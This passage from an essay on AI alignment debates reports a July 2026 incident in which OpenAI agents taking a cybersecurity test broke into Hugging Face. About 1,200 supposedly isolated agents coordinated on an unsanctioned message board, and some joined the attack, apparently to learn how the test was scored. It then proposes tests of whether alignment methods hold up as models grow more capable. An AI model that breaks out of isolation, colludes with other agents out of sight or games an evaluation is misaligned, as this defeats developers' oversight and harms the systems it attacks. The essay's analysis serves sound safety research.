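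In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Capable systems can therefore act together against their developer's wishes even when nobody has trained them to. However, METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Wanting a good score is dangerous in a capable agent, but it is a different failure from pursuing a lasting hidden goal and may need a different remedy.

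None of these cases settles the third claim, because people could still investigate the systems and change them afterwards. A growing list of corrected failures also cannot show that the next one will be correctable, because the list, like Kimball's consultations, contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

The second claim is easier to test. Before training a more capable model, a developer could write down which alignment methods and tests it expects to keep working, apply them unchanged to the new model, and have a separate team look for misbehaviour that those methods and tests missed. If the old methods held up over several large increases in capability, Soares's criticism would be somewhat weaker. If they failed more often with each increase, researchers who rely on them would have to explain how their work applies to the systems that worry them most. Soares could reasonably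 answer that the decisive increase may be unlike the earlier ones. Still, each plan's supporters could say beforehand which of the three claims they reject and what result would change their minds.
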